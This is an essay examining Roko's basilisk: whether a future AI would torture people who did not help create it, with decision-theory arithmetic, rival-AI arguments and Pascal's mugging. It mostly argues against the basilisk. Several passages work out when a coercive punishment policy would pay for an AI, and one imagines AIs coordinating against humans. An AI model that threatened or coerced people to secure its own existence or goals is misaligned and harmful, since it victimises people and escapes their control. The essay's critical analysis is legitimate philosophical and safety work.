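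Partly for this reason, the rule still seems to lack a general proof. For years after Roko's post, nobody had found a satisfactory formal definition of a blackmail-free equilibrium, and more recent work doesn't appear to supply one. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to work out what would follow if a decision procedure gave a different answer. The 2026 post on commitment theory leaves what such a commitment covers to further research. Tennenholtz's theorem suggests why a proof would be difficult. It allows stable outcomes in which the threat works as well as ones in which it fails, so a proof would also have to show why rational agents would reach an outcome in which it fails.

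There is no general proof that an ideal agent would refuse every threat, so it might give in to some. But the basilisk's threat is a clear case, because it demands help that a person would not otherwise give and threatens torture that the AI would otherwise have no reason to inflict.

### People who might give in

People don't follow any of these theories exactly. MacAskill says he is glad he doesn't run CDT or FDT himself, because no brain could do the calculations. People instead use rough rules such as "Don't give in to threats", which takes no mathematics to follow.

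A policy of refusing is also easier to follow with the basilisk than with a blackmailer. Someone who refuses to pay a blackmailer may lose a million dollars the next day, while someone who refuses the basilisk just goes on with her life. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person struggles to intend something that she will have no reason to do when the time comes. Someone refusing the basilisk doesn't have that difficulty, since she has ordinary reasons to keep her money and spend her time as she likes.

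Still, some people do give in to threats. Most parents would probably pay to free a kidnapped child, so some threats against human beings could be worth making. As with the larger policies that Gauthier allowed, punishing 900 refusers can be worthwhile if the policy makes 100 other people help. An AI that could recognize the firm refusers would do better to leave them alone, but one that couldn't, or didn't try, might punish them because its policy worked on others. Refusing therefore doesn't fully protect a person if enough other people would give in.

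In the 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, 1,606 people answered a question about anxiety. Of these, 142 (8.8 percent) said they had felt some about the basilisk, and another 11.8 percent said they had, but only because they worry about everything. The respondents were volunteers, so the figures for the general public may be quite different.

The 142 reported anxiety, but people can be anxious about a threat without complying with it, and the question didn't cover whether they had given money or changed careers. If all 142 had helped to build an AI because of its policy of punishing, the policy would have been worthwhile for the AI at the numbers in the game, since 8.8 percent is well above 2.4 percent.

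Even if some people donated out of fear of the basilisk, they were reacting to a forum post and not to any AI's real policy, so they gave no AI a reason to punish. People therefore don't have to rely on the refusal argument alone, and anyone frightened into donating can stop.

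## Would a benevolent AI punish those who did not help?

Most of the objections so far apply equally to an AI that saves lives and one that makes paperclips. Both would benefit from people's help but gain nothing by later punishing those who didn't give it. But the AI in Roko's post was benevolent, and many people who hear about it immediately object that a benevolent AI wouldn't torture anyone.

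Yudkowsky denied that Roko's AI could count as friendly, or even as utilitarian, because torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values. This is partly a matter of definition, since an AI that tortures people can't be benevolent if the word rules out torture. But a team might still set out to make a benevolent AI and end up with one that tortures its donors, which is what Roko was worried about.

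RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as giving "probability ~0" to a Friendly AI torturing people who hadn't helped it exist. He has also written that it was obvious to him that no AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would do this. Roko didn't find it obvious, so Yudkowsky's prediction needs an argument.

### What people would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man called Fred who decides to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts other people and has to be stopped. An AI that could examine Fred's mind would find that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. So killing Steve isn't what Fred wants in the sense that matters, and an AI that did it for him would not be helping him.

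If people wanted to torture non-helpers out of anger, the AI would set that wish aside in the same way. But Roko's AI punishes a few people because it has calculated that this will save many more, not because it is angry, so the example of Fred doesn't address Roko's argument.

Yudkowsky noticed that people often imagine a benevolent AI doing something awful and then say "Yuck". He replied that the AI is supposed to follow the part of them that says "Yuck", not the part that imagined the awful thing. Nearly everyone who hears about the basilisk, including Roko, recoils from it, and an AI trying to work out what people want would have to take that into account.

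CEV also isn't a program for adding up welfare. In the same paper, Yudkowsky warned against building an AI around a few fine-sounding moral principles, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and the AI would override whatever its builders left out. For example, it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. "Save as many lives as possible" is a principle of this kind. Roko's description of the punishment as "oh-so-very utilitarian" fits a simpler AI than the one Yudkowsky had proposed.

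Roko could answer that people might become utilitarians if they knew more and thought better, and then the AI would too. Yudkowsky's paper gives this answer some support. He wrote that something about the future is guaranteed to horrify people today, however well things go, in the way that much of modern America would have horrified Americans in 1800. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. So people's disgust at the basilisk now doesn't prove that they would still feel it on reflection.

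I don't think this helps Roko much. The abolitionists in the example would have had to give up a prejudice. To approve of the basilisk, people would have to give up their objection to torturing someone who has attacked nobody, and it's hard to see what they could learn that would persuade them to. They would also be judging the punishment after the AI had arrived, when punishing people could no longer save anyone.

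The paper also describes safeguards. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen, and a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Under these rules, the intended victims could probably block the punishment. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. The judge would presumably reject an outcome in which donors were tortured.

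But before he finished the paper, he decided that the rules about agreement might not belong in the AI's starting design, and he wasn't sure that a Last Judge would be necessary. He also accepted that an AI could work as designed and still harm people. His stated aim was "to actually help humans; as opposed to, say, harming them", but he said he wouldn't trust any design until he saw that it worked. The objection is therefore convincing for an AI that succeeds in following people's considered wishes, but it can't guarantee that an attempt to build one will succeed.

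### Could saving lives justify the punishment?

If the attempt goes wrong in the way Roko feared, and the AI simply adds up welfare, the case for punishing people is stronger than it first appears.

Roughly 150,000 people die each day. If the AI could prevent all of these deaths and its threat brought it into existence one day sooner, the threat would save 150,000 lives. If the AI then punished 1,000 people, it would have saved 150 lives for each person punished. If everyone it saved lived another 40 years, they would gain 6 million years of life in total. If each punishment were a year of torture, the AI would inflict 1,000 years of torture, and the harm would outweigh the benefit only if a year of torture were more than 6,000 times as bad as an ordinary year is good.

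People already accept some reasoning of this kind. During an epidemic, a government may confine healthy travelers who have done nothing wrong, because a few of them could be carrying a disease that would kill thousands. Some of Roko's readers accepted much more. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the Singularity Institute used to claim that every dollar donated to it saved eight lives. By that estimate, someone who spends $1,000 on a vacation lets 8,000 people die. The article also points out that Yudkowsky has defended torturing one person for 50 years if it would keep dust specks out of the eyes of enough other people. Someone who agrees with him can't reject Roko's conclusion just because it involves torture.

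The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that every delay in developing advanced technology loses an enormous number of potential happy lives, because a civilization spread across the stars could support so many. But he concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed, since a catastrophe could prevent all of those lives, while a delay prevents only a small fraction of them. If frightened donors rush a project and add even 1 in 10,000 to the chance that it kills all 8 billion people on Earth, the expected loss is 800,000 lives, more than die worldwide in five days. An AI that wanted to save lives would therefore not want people to build it as fast as possible regardless of the risk.

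The arithmetic also limits how severe the punishment could be. If each of the 1,000 people suffered for a million years, that would be a billion years of torture, far more than the 6 million years of life gained. The AI might extend the lives it saved, but it would still have reason to use the mildest punishment that worked, such as a fine if that were enough. The eternal torture in popular versions of the story doesn't follow from Roko's reasoning about a benevolent AI.

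The argument for urgency also has a problem. To punish non-helpers who died long ago, the AI in Roko's scenario may have to recreate them. *Roko's basilisk* points out that an AI able to do this could presumably also recreate the people it arrived too late to save. If a copy of a dead person is that person, as the threat assumes, those deaths were not final, and arriving earlier would save much less. If the copy is someone else, the deaths were final, but torturing the copy doesn't punish the non-helper. This problem disappears if the non-helpers are still alive when the AI arrives, or if the AI can recreate only people who left unusually good records.

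### The day is already gained or lost

Even if the non-helpers are still alive, punishing them can't make the AI arrive a day earlier, as the calculation assumes, because its arrival date is already fixed by then. Punishing 1,000 people would therefore save nobody and add 1,000 victims. An indifferent AI would only waste some resources by doing this, but a benevolent one would cause the kind of harm it exists to prevent.

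A benevolent AI could favor punishment only if it chose a whole policy, as updateless decision theory recommends, and if that policy made people help. Even then, it would need a stronger reason to punish than an indifferent AI would, because it counts the suffering of the people it punishes.

In the two-move game, if 10 percent of people would help anyway, a policy of punishing is worthwhile for an indifferent AI only if it raises that figure above 12.2 percent. For a benevolent AI that also counts the person's losses (10 if she helps, 1,000 if it punishes her), the policy must raise the figure above 97 percent.

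| How the AI values the outcome | Her help is worth | Share of people who must help before punishing pays |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores her losses | 40 | 12.2 percent |
| It counts her losses as its own | 40 | 97.4 percent |
| It counts her losses as its own | 40,000 | 12.2 percent |

The last row shows a case that favors Roko's argument. If her help saves so many lives that it is worth a thousand times as much, the benevolent AI needs no more cooperation than the indifferent one did. So a welfare-adding AI could have a reason to adopt the policy if the stakes were high and the threat worked.

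If people can't see a future AI's policy, that policy doesn't affect whether they help, so the same number of lives would be saved with or without the torture.

### Why not offer a reward?

Even if people could see the AI's policy, a benevolent AI would still want to know whether it could get their help without hurting anyone, most obviously by rewarding them. *Roko's basilisk* notes that Roko didn't suggest rewards in his post, although other people have.

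A person's incentive to help is the difference between how the AI will treat her if she helps and how it will treat her if she doesn't. In the game, helping leaves her 10 worse off, so a guaranteed reward of more than 10 would be enough. If 100 people out of 1,000 respond, the AI has to reward those 100. If a threat persuaded the same number, it would have to torture the other 900. Mistakes are also less serious with rewards, because an AI that misreads the records might give a prize to someone who did nothing, which is better than torturing someone who gave her savings.

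Threats have one advantage over rewards, because the AI doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. If all 1,000 people gave in, it would have nobody to punish, but if it had promised rewards, it would have to reward all 1,000. An AI that cared only about its resources might therefore prefer threats. But a benevolent AI wants people to be well off, so it would hardly see making its helpers happy as a loss.

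The AI's benevolence also makes its promises easier to believe than its threats. Once it existed, it would gain no more help by following through on either. But it could keep a promise just by doing more for some people than it otherwise would, whereas carrying out a threat would go against its values.

If a benevolent AI means to give everyone health, comfort and a long life, it can't also use these to reward helpers unless it withholds them from others. It could still offer helpers a larger share of whatever remains scarce, such as land or public honor. These rewards would motivate people less than the fear of torture, so an AI that judges outcomes by total welfare might conclude that only a threat would be strong enough. But it would first have to consider milder penalties, such as a smaller share of the new wealth.

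None of this gives people a reason to fund an AI in the hope of a reward, because they can't predict which future AI would reward them any better than which would punish them.

In his 2010 rebuke, Yudkowsky suggested that a Friendly AI might do roughly the opposite of what Roko feared. If other superintelligences had blackmailed people into doing something, the Friendly AI could cancel out the effects, so that the blackmailers gained nothing and had no reason to try. He later remarked, in a discussion of bargaining, that sane agents should oppose anyone who works out what others would most hate and threatens them with it, because nobody should want to live in a world full of such threats. A benevolent AI that tortured non-helpers would help create that world.

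### The mob with pitchforks

Roko's calculation assumes that a threatened person will either help or do nothing, but they could also fight back. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* recounts that a commenter called Gerard predicted a mob with pitchforks, and that Roko sided with the mob.

The threat was supposed to motivate people like Roko, who knew about the dangers of AI, took the possibility of punishment seriously and knew people at the institute. He responded by arguing publicly against the AI's design. If many people reacted as he did, a policy of punishment would delay the AI or make it less likely to exist.

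A benevolent AI would also have to count the ways its threat could delay its own creation. Suppose the threat raises enough money to bring the AI forward by one day, but the public outcry leads to lawsuits and new laws that delay it by a week. The AI then arrives six days late, and 900,000 people die who might have lived. A less extreme demand could also backfire, because people who give up everything for a cause often burn out, and seeing their sacrifice tends to put others off.

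The AI's builders are best placed to resist. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had ever expected a particular design to torture people in this way, "I would just build a different AI instead", and he seemed offended that anyone thought otherwise.

His remark points to a dilemma for the basilisk. The threat can influence donors only if they can tell that the AI will punish people. But the builders know far more about the design than donors do, so if donors can tell, the builders can too, and can change it. If even the builders can't tell, the donors can't either, so their donations don't depend on what the AI will do.

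The builders might see the problem and go ahead anyway, perhaps because they were strict utilitarians who thought the punishment was justified, or because they were racing a competitor and wouldn't stop to fix it. But then people outside the project would have good reason to stop it, and the builders would have to worry about being punished themselves. Roko thought the less generous half of those who had tried to help might suffer, and some of the builders would probably be in that half.

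### Do non-helpers deserve it?

A utilitarian justifies punishment by the good it does, usually by deterring other people. Critics often object that this could justify punishing an innocent person if it deterred enough people. For example, a sheriff might frame a stranger to stop a riot. The basilisk is a more extreme case, because its victims may have broken no law and its punishment comes too late to deter anyone.

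Many people think instead that punishment should give wrongdoers what they deserve. On this view, punishing the non-helper can be justified even though it prevents nothing, as long as she is guilty and the punishment is proportionate. Whether she did anything wrong is debatable. Some philosophers argue that well-off people are seriously at fault if they could save lives cheaply and don't. Someone who agreed might blame a non-helper who was sure her money would save thousands. But those who hold this view don't propose torturing people for giving too little to charity.

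Roko's version also punishes people who deserve it less than those it spares, whether or not the threat is useful. Someone who gave 40 percent of her income might suffer for not giving more, while her neighbor, who gave nothing and never thought about the subject, would live in abundance.

The science fiction writer Charles Stross has questioned whether people today would bear much responsibility for a superintelligence's late arrival. According to *Roko's basilisk*, he argues that it might develop from a simpler "seed" AI that repeatedly improved itself, so present-day humans would have only a very indirect part in creating it. Holding one of them deeply responsible for the delay would be "like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother" for failing to foresee what her descendants would do.

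The comparison is imperfect because a non-helper by definition knew that the AI was possible, while Hitler's great-great-grandmother could not have known about him. But the non-helper couldn't have known which project would lead to the AI or what her money would achieve, so Stross's point about remoteness mostly holds. It applies less to an engineer who could have finished the seed AI and chose not to. It also applies only to blame. If punishing people really did bring in money, the fact that each of them was only slightly responsible wouldn't matter to an AI that cared about results.

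Other moral views forbid some acts even when the results would be good. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means. An AI that tortured one person so that others would have donated would be treating her this way, and Kant's view would forbid it even if the torture saved 150 lives. Ordinary criminal punishment also deters people, but a fair legal system announces its rules in advance and punishes only those who break them. Nobody with authority has announced a duty to fund a future AI, and the only notice was a forum post whose author was arguing against the AI.

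These considerations give a benevolent AI reasons not to punish, but only if it accepts them. An AI that just adds up welfare gives no weight to whether people deserve punishment or are being used as a means, which is why Roko thought such an AI dangerous. An AI that followed people's considered wishes probably would give weight to both, because most people care about them.

### AIs that are indifferent or cruel

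The benevolence objection doesn't apply to an AI that seeks to exist for the sake of some other goal, such as making paperclips. That AI would give no weight to how much a non-helper suffered, whether she deserved it, or whether people would have objected, so people have to rely on the other objections.

An indifferent AI also gives people less reason to help it, because it isn't trying to save anyone. If the paperclip maker takes the materials people need to live, it may kill its helpers along with everyone else. They could hope only to avoid being tortured first, and they would have endangered everyone else for that.

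In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a purely cruel computer called AM blames humanity for its tormented existence. It kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Helping to create an AI like that would be no protection, and it might hate its creators most.

An AI that would torture everyone, whether or not they had helped build it, gives nobody a reason to help. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone will build this AI, and that each person would lose 1,000 units of well-being from the torture. A person who does nothing has an expected loss of 10 units. If she helps and raises the chance to 1.1 percent, her expected loss from the torture rises to 11 units, and she loses another 10 by helping. A more frightening AI would give her more reason to keep people from building it.

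A cruel AI that promised to spare its helpers could credibly threaten everyone else, because it would enjoy punishing them. But helpers would also have to trust it to leave them alone once it no longer needed them, and its enjoyment of hurting people would give it a reason to break its word.

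## Do threats from rival AIs cancel out?

Suppose a person helps the basilisk because she is afraid of it. The first superintelligence might instead be a different AI that punishes her for having helped. If the two threats are equally likely and equally bad, helping doesn't make her any safer. Philosophers made the same objection to Pascal's wager, an argument for believing in God, long before the basilisk was proposed.

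### From many gods to many AIs

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they doubt that he exists. If God exists, believers gain an infinite reward, and if he doesn't, they have given up only the finite pleasures that a religious life excludes. Even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite loss.

Denis Diderot replied in the following century that an imam could argue the same way. J. L. Mackie made the point more fully in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982). He wrote that even if only one church offers salvation, it may be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin rather than the Church of Rome. He added that a god might prefer honest doubters to people who had talked themselves into belief for the sake of a reward, in which case people would lose by taking the bet.

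According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky noted in the original 2010 discussion that it was just as reasonable to postulate an opposing AI as to postulate Roko's. In 2020 Roko himself compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and argued that the many-gods reply to the wager also refutes the basilisk.

The two arguments differ in the size of the stakes. Pascal's reward is infinite, so its expected value is infinite whether the chance of getting it is 1 percent or 99 percent. His calculation therefore gives no reason to choose one god over another. The philosopher George Schlesinger suggested breaking such ties by choosing the most probable god, but that rule doesn't follow from the calculation.

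Popular versions of the basilisk with eternal torture have the same difficulty. If helping and not helping each carry any chance of eternal torture, both choices have infinitely bad expected results, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. RationalWiki interprets the punishment Roko described as very large but finite. In that case, small differences in probability matter, and the rival threats have to be compared more carefully.

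### What would the rivals do?

The simplest rival punishes people for helping the basilisk and leaves everyone else alone. A LessWrong user called Interstice described a similar case, in which two AIs both want to exist and hate each other, and AI B tortures anyone who helped AI A. B's threat discourages people from helping A, so it can cancel A's threat.

But it isn't obvious why B would spare people who did nothing. B wants to exist too, so by the basilisk's own reasoning it would do better to demand help for itself. It would then punish people who did nothing along with those who helped A, so its threat would give no one a reason to choose one over the other. To offset A's threat, B has to treat A's helpers worse than bystanders. It might, since they did more to keep it from existing.

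Competitors that each demand everything for themselves therefore weaken the basilisk's threat without canceling it. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone builds an AI of this kind, that a person it punishes would lose 1,000,000 points, and that helping an AI means giving up 10 points. If only one such AI is possible, her expected loss from doing nothing is 1,000 points, and helping removes all of it. If the same 1 in 1,000 chance is split equally among 1,000 possible AIs, she can satisfy only one of them. Helping it reduces her expected loss by 1 point, so it isn't worth doing. With only 50 possible AIs, helping one would reduce her expected loss by 20 points, so she would still have a reason to help.

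Another kind of rival would undo the effects of blackmail, as Yudkowsky suggested a Friendly AI might. In a comment reproduced in the LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he limits the proposal to people moved by "true rather than imagined blackmail", which would exclude someone who donated after frightening herself with a forum post.

Governments have tried something similar with kidnapping. In 1991 Italy began freezing the assets of victims' families so that they couldn't pay ransoms. The policy was meant to make kidnapping unprofitable, and it didn't require the state to threaten anyone with something worse.

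Suppose that in the two-move game, an updateless AI's policy of punishing raises the chance that a person helps from 10 to 50 percent. The extra help raises the AI's average payoff by 16 (40 percent of 40), and carrying out the threat lowers it by 0.5 (half of 1). A Friendly AI would have to cancel about 97 percent of the gain from the extra help before the threat stopped being worthwhile. That would be hard to do, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain in his comment how a Friendly AI could affect a blackmailer that might exist in a different possible future.

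Rolf Nelson proposed threatening the AI instead. A commenter in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* describes how this might work. People would commit to creating thousands of other AIs, which would simulate the whole situation and punish any AI that tries to torture a simulated person. An AI that can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations would then have a reason to behave well. The commenter thought this could make even a paperclip-making AI act like a benevolent one.

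Another commenter objected that it would mean creating intelligent beings to punish them, which is much the same as what people object to in the basilisk. A rule of thumb from Yudkowsky would avoid this. He guessed that children in his fictional world of dath ilan would learn to destroy any agent that threatens others with what they most hate, but not to threaten it in the same way.

Finally, some rivals might make people a better offer. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* imagined AIs competing for supporters as companies compete for customers.

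| AI | What it asks for | What supporters get | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's Basilisk | Everything they have | No punishment | Punishment |
| Roko's Judge | Everything they have | A great reward | Punishment |
| Roko's Discounter | Any contribution, even one cent | A great reward | Punishment |
| Roko's Benefactor | Any contribution, even one cent | A great reward | No punishment |

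The commenter argued that rational people would prefer the Judge to the Basilisk because it offers more, and the Discounter to the Judge because it offers the same thing but demands less, just as shoppers would choose the cheaper of two equally good detergents. Most people would also rather not see others tortured, so the Benefactor might win.

The last step depends on people being kind. Someone who cared only about herself would choose the Discounter over an equally likely Benefactor, because supporting the Discounter brings the same reward and protects her from its punishment. Another commenter replied that the AIs could promise anything and needn't keep their word, so the winner might be "Roko's Deceiver". An AI that asked for so little would also raise less money than its competitors.

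The comparison is useful because the basilisk's demand is as imaginary as these AIs' offers. A person who feels bound to obey an AI she has only imagined could just as easily imagine one that asks for a cent. That better offer still doesn't cancel the basilisk's threat. It gives her a reason to do something else with her money, but the basilisk is just as likely to punish her unless her support for its competitor keeps it from existing.

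### How close do the chances have to be?

The only rival whose threat directly cancels the basilisk's is one that punishes helpers, so its probability is the one to compare with the basilisk's. Let pA be the probability of an AI that punishes non-helpers, and pB the probability of one that punishes helpers. Both would inflict the same harm, H, and helping leaves a person worse off by C.

If she does nothing, her expected loss is pA × H. If she helps, it is pB × H plus the cost of helping. Helping is therefore better for her only if

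(pA − pB)H > C

If the two chances are exactly equal, the left side is zero no matter how terrible the punishment is. If the rival is more likely, the left side is negative, and she has a reason not to help even if helping requires no sacrifice.

But suppose the chances are only roughly equal. Let pA be one in a million (0.000001), let pB be 10 percent smaller (0.0000009), and let helping reduce the helper's payoff by 10, as it does in the two-move game.

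| Harm of the punishment | Expected harm if she does nothing | Expected harm if she helps | Reduction from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

With the smallest punishment, she loses 10 by helping and avoids an expected loss of 1, so the threats effectively cancel. With the largest, she avoids an expected loss of 100 and should help, even though the probabilities are the same in every row. At a harm of 1,000,000,000, the threats would cancel only if the probabilities were within 1 percent of each other. If the harm were a thousand times greater, they would have to be within a thousandth of 1 percent.

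Nobody can estimate the chance of either AI to anything like that accuracy. Pointing out that for every AI making one demand there is probably another making the opposite demand therefore shows only that the threats partly cancel. When someone can imagine a punishment as severe as she likes, the remaining threat still seems worth obeying. If the harms differ, the comparison is between pA times the first harm and pB times the second, so a crueler basilisk could outweigh a likelier rival.

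One way to get an exact cancellation is to apply the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any of them. If nothing suggests that an AI would be more inclined to punish non-helpers than helpers, then pA equals pB and the harm drops out of the calculation. RationalWiki takes roughly this view when it argues that reading about the basilisk leaves people, for all practical purposes, as ignorant of future AIs' motives as before.

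The principle gives different answers depending on how people divide up the possibilities. Someone who lists two demands, "help" and "don't help", will give them equal chances. Someone who lists the goals an AI might have, such as making paperclips or proving theorems, may notice that an AI with almost any of them would benefit from existing, and so give "help" the larger share. Philosophers found the same difficulty when comparing many possible gods. It is easy to invent a god who punishes everyone who believes in him, but many people think an invented god deserves a lower probability than one with a long tradition.

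A person might also have evidence that she can't fully trust. Suppose she is sure that pA and pB differ by one in ten million, as in the table, but her argument that pA is larger has only a 51 percent chance of being right. Her expected difference is then only 2 percent as large (51 percent minus 49 percent). At a harm of 1,000,000,000, helping now reduces her expected harm by 2 instead of 100, which is less than she gives up by helping. This correction is sensible, and most arguments about distant superintelligences probably deserve a larger one. But if the punishment were ten times worse, the reduction would rise to 20.

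### Should anyone act on such tiny chances?

If a large enough punishment can always outweigh the doubts, the method of calculation may be wrong. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2007 under the name "Pascal's mugging", and Nick Bostrom wrote a short dialogue about it, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). In it, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to come back the next day with something better. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger then says he has magical powers and can give Pascal extra days of happy life, and Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion.

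The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the offer is worth 100 days on average, 99 more than the money. He hands over the wallet. If he had put the probability lower, the mugger could have promised more.

Almost everyone agrees that Pascal shouldn't pay, but not on what is wrong with his reasoning. According to RationalWiki's article, Roko used similar reasoning in the original thread. When someone objected that even one in a billion was too high a chance for his AI, he answered that 10^50 lives were at stake, which at those odds is still 10^41 expected lives.

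One solution is bounded utility, which limits how good or bad an outcome can count as. In the example with the table, helping is worthwhile only if the punishment counts as a loss of more than 100,000,000, so a person who treats no outcome as worse than a loss of 50,000,000 would never help. Some such limit seems plausible. A second year of torture is terrible, but it is less clear that the billionth year should count for as much in a decision as the first.

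A limit also has the odd consequence that a person whose losses were already close to it would hardly care whether they became a thousand times worse. And the limit has to be low enough for the probabilities in question. At Roko's odds of about 1 in 500, if there were no rival, any punishment worse than 5,000 would justify accepting a loss of 10 to help, so a limit of 50,000,000 would make no difference.

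Another solution is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, and such men don't worry about it. This rule would dismiss a one in a million chance of meeting the basilisk, but not Roko's figure of 1 in 500.

But small risks add up. The chance of dying on any one short car journey is far below 1 in 10,000, so a driver who applied Buffon's rule to each journey would never wear a seat belt, even though the risk over a lifetime of driving is serious. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a much lower cutoff in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). A lower cutoff avoids more of these bad results, but it also rules out fewer muggers' threats.

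Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* why it is hard to find a rule that everyone will like. Someone on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years but has a 99.9 percent chance of working. He then offers a hundred years if she accepts another 0.1 percent reduction in that chance, and so on. After 50,000 trades that each looked sensible, she has a ticket for an unimaginably long life, with about a 2 in 10^22 chance of working.

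She can refuse one of the trades, even though it offers ten times as much for a tiny extra risk. She can accept the final ticket. Or she can say that each ticket was better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has to accept something like one of these options. Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), have concluded that people should accept the gambles.

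There is therefore no agreed rule for dismissing every tiny chance of an enormous harm. A person who ignores the basilisk because its probability is so small is doing what nearly everyone does with Pascal's mugger, but she can't cite a theorem that proves her right.

Even someone who accepts such gambles wouldn't necessarily help the basilisk, because she would have to add up every tiny chance of an enormous outcome, and the basilisk is only one of them. RationalWiki notes that many less detailed possibilities are more probable and should therefore come first. For instance, helping to rush the development of a powerful AI might endanger everyone alive, and explaining that danger requires no decision theory. She would also have to count hell, which religions have threatened people with for much longer than anyone has worried about AI.

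If only one of these AIs can become the dominant superintelligence, the candidates' chances also can't add up to more than 1. Someone who gave each of 1,000 frightening AIs a 1 in 500 chance would have a total of 2. She would have to cut her estimates by at least half on average, and a vivid story about one of the AIs isn't a reason to leave its estimate unchanged.

### Is the basilisk likelier than its rivals?

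Defenders of the basilisk think they can do better than guess, because people don't have to consider every mind that could exist. One LessWrong commenter estimated that 10^100 or more minds might bargain with each other, which would make any particular one negligible. A defender replied that people would have built the basilisk and that it would be on the same planet as the people it threatens. This is a fair answer, because the relevant candidates are the AIs people might actually build, and some of these are much likelier than others.

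But builders' preferences don't clearly favor the basilisk. Developers mostly want AIs that are useful and people will pay for, so an AI that tortures anyone is less likely, whichever side it takes. If something goes wrong, it is hard to say which side the AI would take. A defender might suggest that AIs will learn about the basilisk from human writing and imitate it, but they would also learn about Frankenstein's creature, which took revenge on its maker.

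A related argument is that the basilisk's fame might make it the threat that both people and AIs settle on, since far more people have heard of it than of an AI that punishes helpers. Economists call such a choice a focal point. For example, two friends who have lost each other in a city may both go to the main station because each expects the other to think of it. Interstice replied that an idea's fame among people today has very little to do with which superintelligence will exist. Fame would matter more if a future AI had to choose a threat that people would recognize. But then the AI would only need people to expect the punishment, and whether they expected it wouldn't depend on what the AI later did.

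The best argument for treating the two threats differently is that almost any AI would benefit from existing. A god who punishes believers is as easy to imagine as one who rewards them, but an AI that punished people for helping to create it would be undermining itself, so it is much less plausible. This is a good reason to think that more AIs would want help than would want people to refuse it. However, the argument doesn't rule out a rival that punishes people for helping a competitor, because that rival would also benefit from existing. As Interstice put it to a defender, making one AI more likely makes another less likely.

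The defender can next argue that all these AIs would share a demand. They might all want people to speed up AI research in general, so that whichever one arrives will arrive sooner. Their combined threats would then work more like the threat from a single basilisk.

Whether the threats cancel out depends on how speeding up the projects changes each AI's chance of being built first. Suppose two projects are equally likely to build the first superintelligence. Each project's AI gets a payoff of 100 if it arrives early, 60 if it arrives late and nothing if the other project wins. If everyone works at the normal pace, each AI gets 30 on average. If people speed up both projects equally, each gets 50, so both AIs would want people to hurry.

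Now suppose one project is careful and the other is reckless, and that in a rush the reckless project would win 80 percent of the time. Its AI would get 80 on average, and the careful project's AI would get 20. The careful project's AI would want people to slow down, and by the basilisk's reasoning it should threaten those who didn't. An AI that cared about people would have a further reason to want a slowdown, since a rushed project is more likely to kill them.

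People who take the basilisk seriously already disagree about what it would demand. Roko's AI would punish people for giving too little to reduce existential risk. One defender of the later version, in which the AI need not be benevolent, has suggested that a frightened person could help it by resigning from a job in AI safety research. Each AI would treat obedience to the other as failure to help. The conflict between rival demands therefore already exists between two versions of the basilisk, and isn't only a hypothetical that critics invented.

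Some people have also found the opposite threat more frightening, that an AI would punish them for trying to help rather than for doing too little. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had been part of the same community as many LessWrong readers, had feared that unfriendly AIs would torture her for trying to save the world.

One person's fear is very weak evidence about what any future AI would do, and so are the fears of people who worry about the basilisk. But in this case the same community and ideas produced the opposite fear, which makes it harder to argue that the basilisk must be the likelier threat because people find it so compelling.

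pA and pB therefore remain uncertain, and may be somewhat unequal. An AI's wish to exist is a modest reason to think that more AIs would demand help than inaction, but nobody has a good reason to think that the AIs demanding help would agree on what counts as help.

### Could the AIs cooperate instead?

AIs that can influence people acausally might also be able to bargain with each other. A defender of the basilisk can therefore argue that the possible AIs wouldn't make threats that cancel out. They could instead agree that whichever of them comes to exist will punish people who did nothing to speed up AI, which would benefit all of them.

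Interstice doubted that AIs without human values would be natural allies, since they might differ from each other as much as they differ from an AI that cares about people. Interstice also suggested that AIs with roughly human values could be the largest single group, because partly successful attempts to give an AI good values would produce similar results, while failures could produce almost any goal. For example, if 20 percent of possible AIs had something like human values and the other 80 percent were spread evenly over 1,000 unrelated goals, each of those goals would have a share of only 0.08 percent.

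The defender replied that none of the other AIs minds if people suffer, so they could combine against the few that do. This is possible, but being indifferent to suffering doesn't give them a reason to cause it. The 80 percent would also need to agree on a demand, and they would still disagree about which of them people should help to build.

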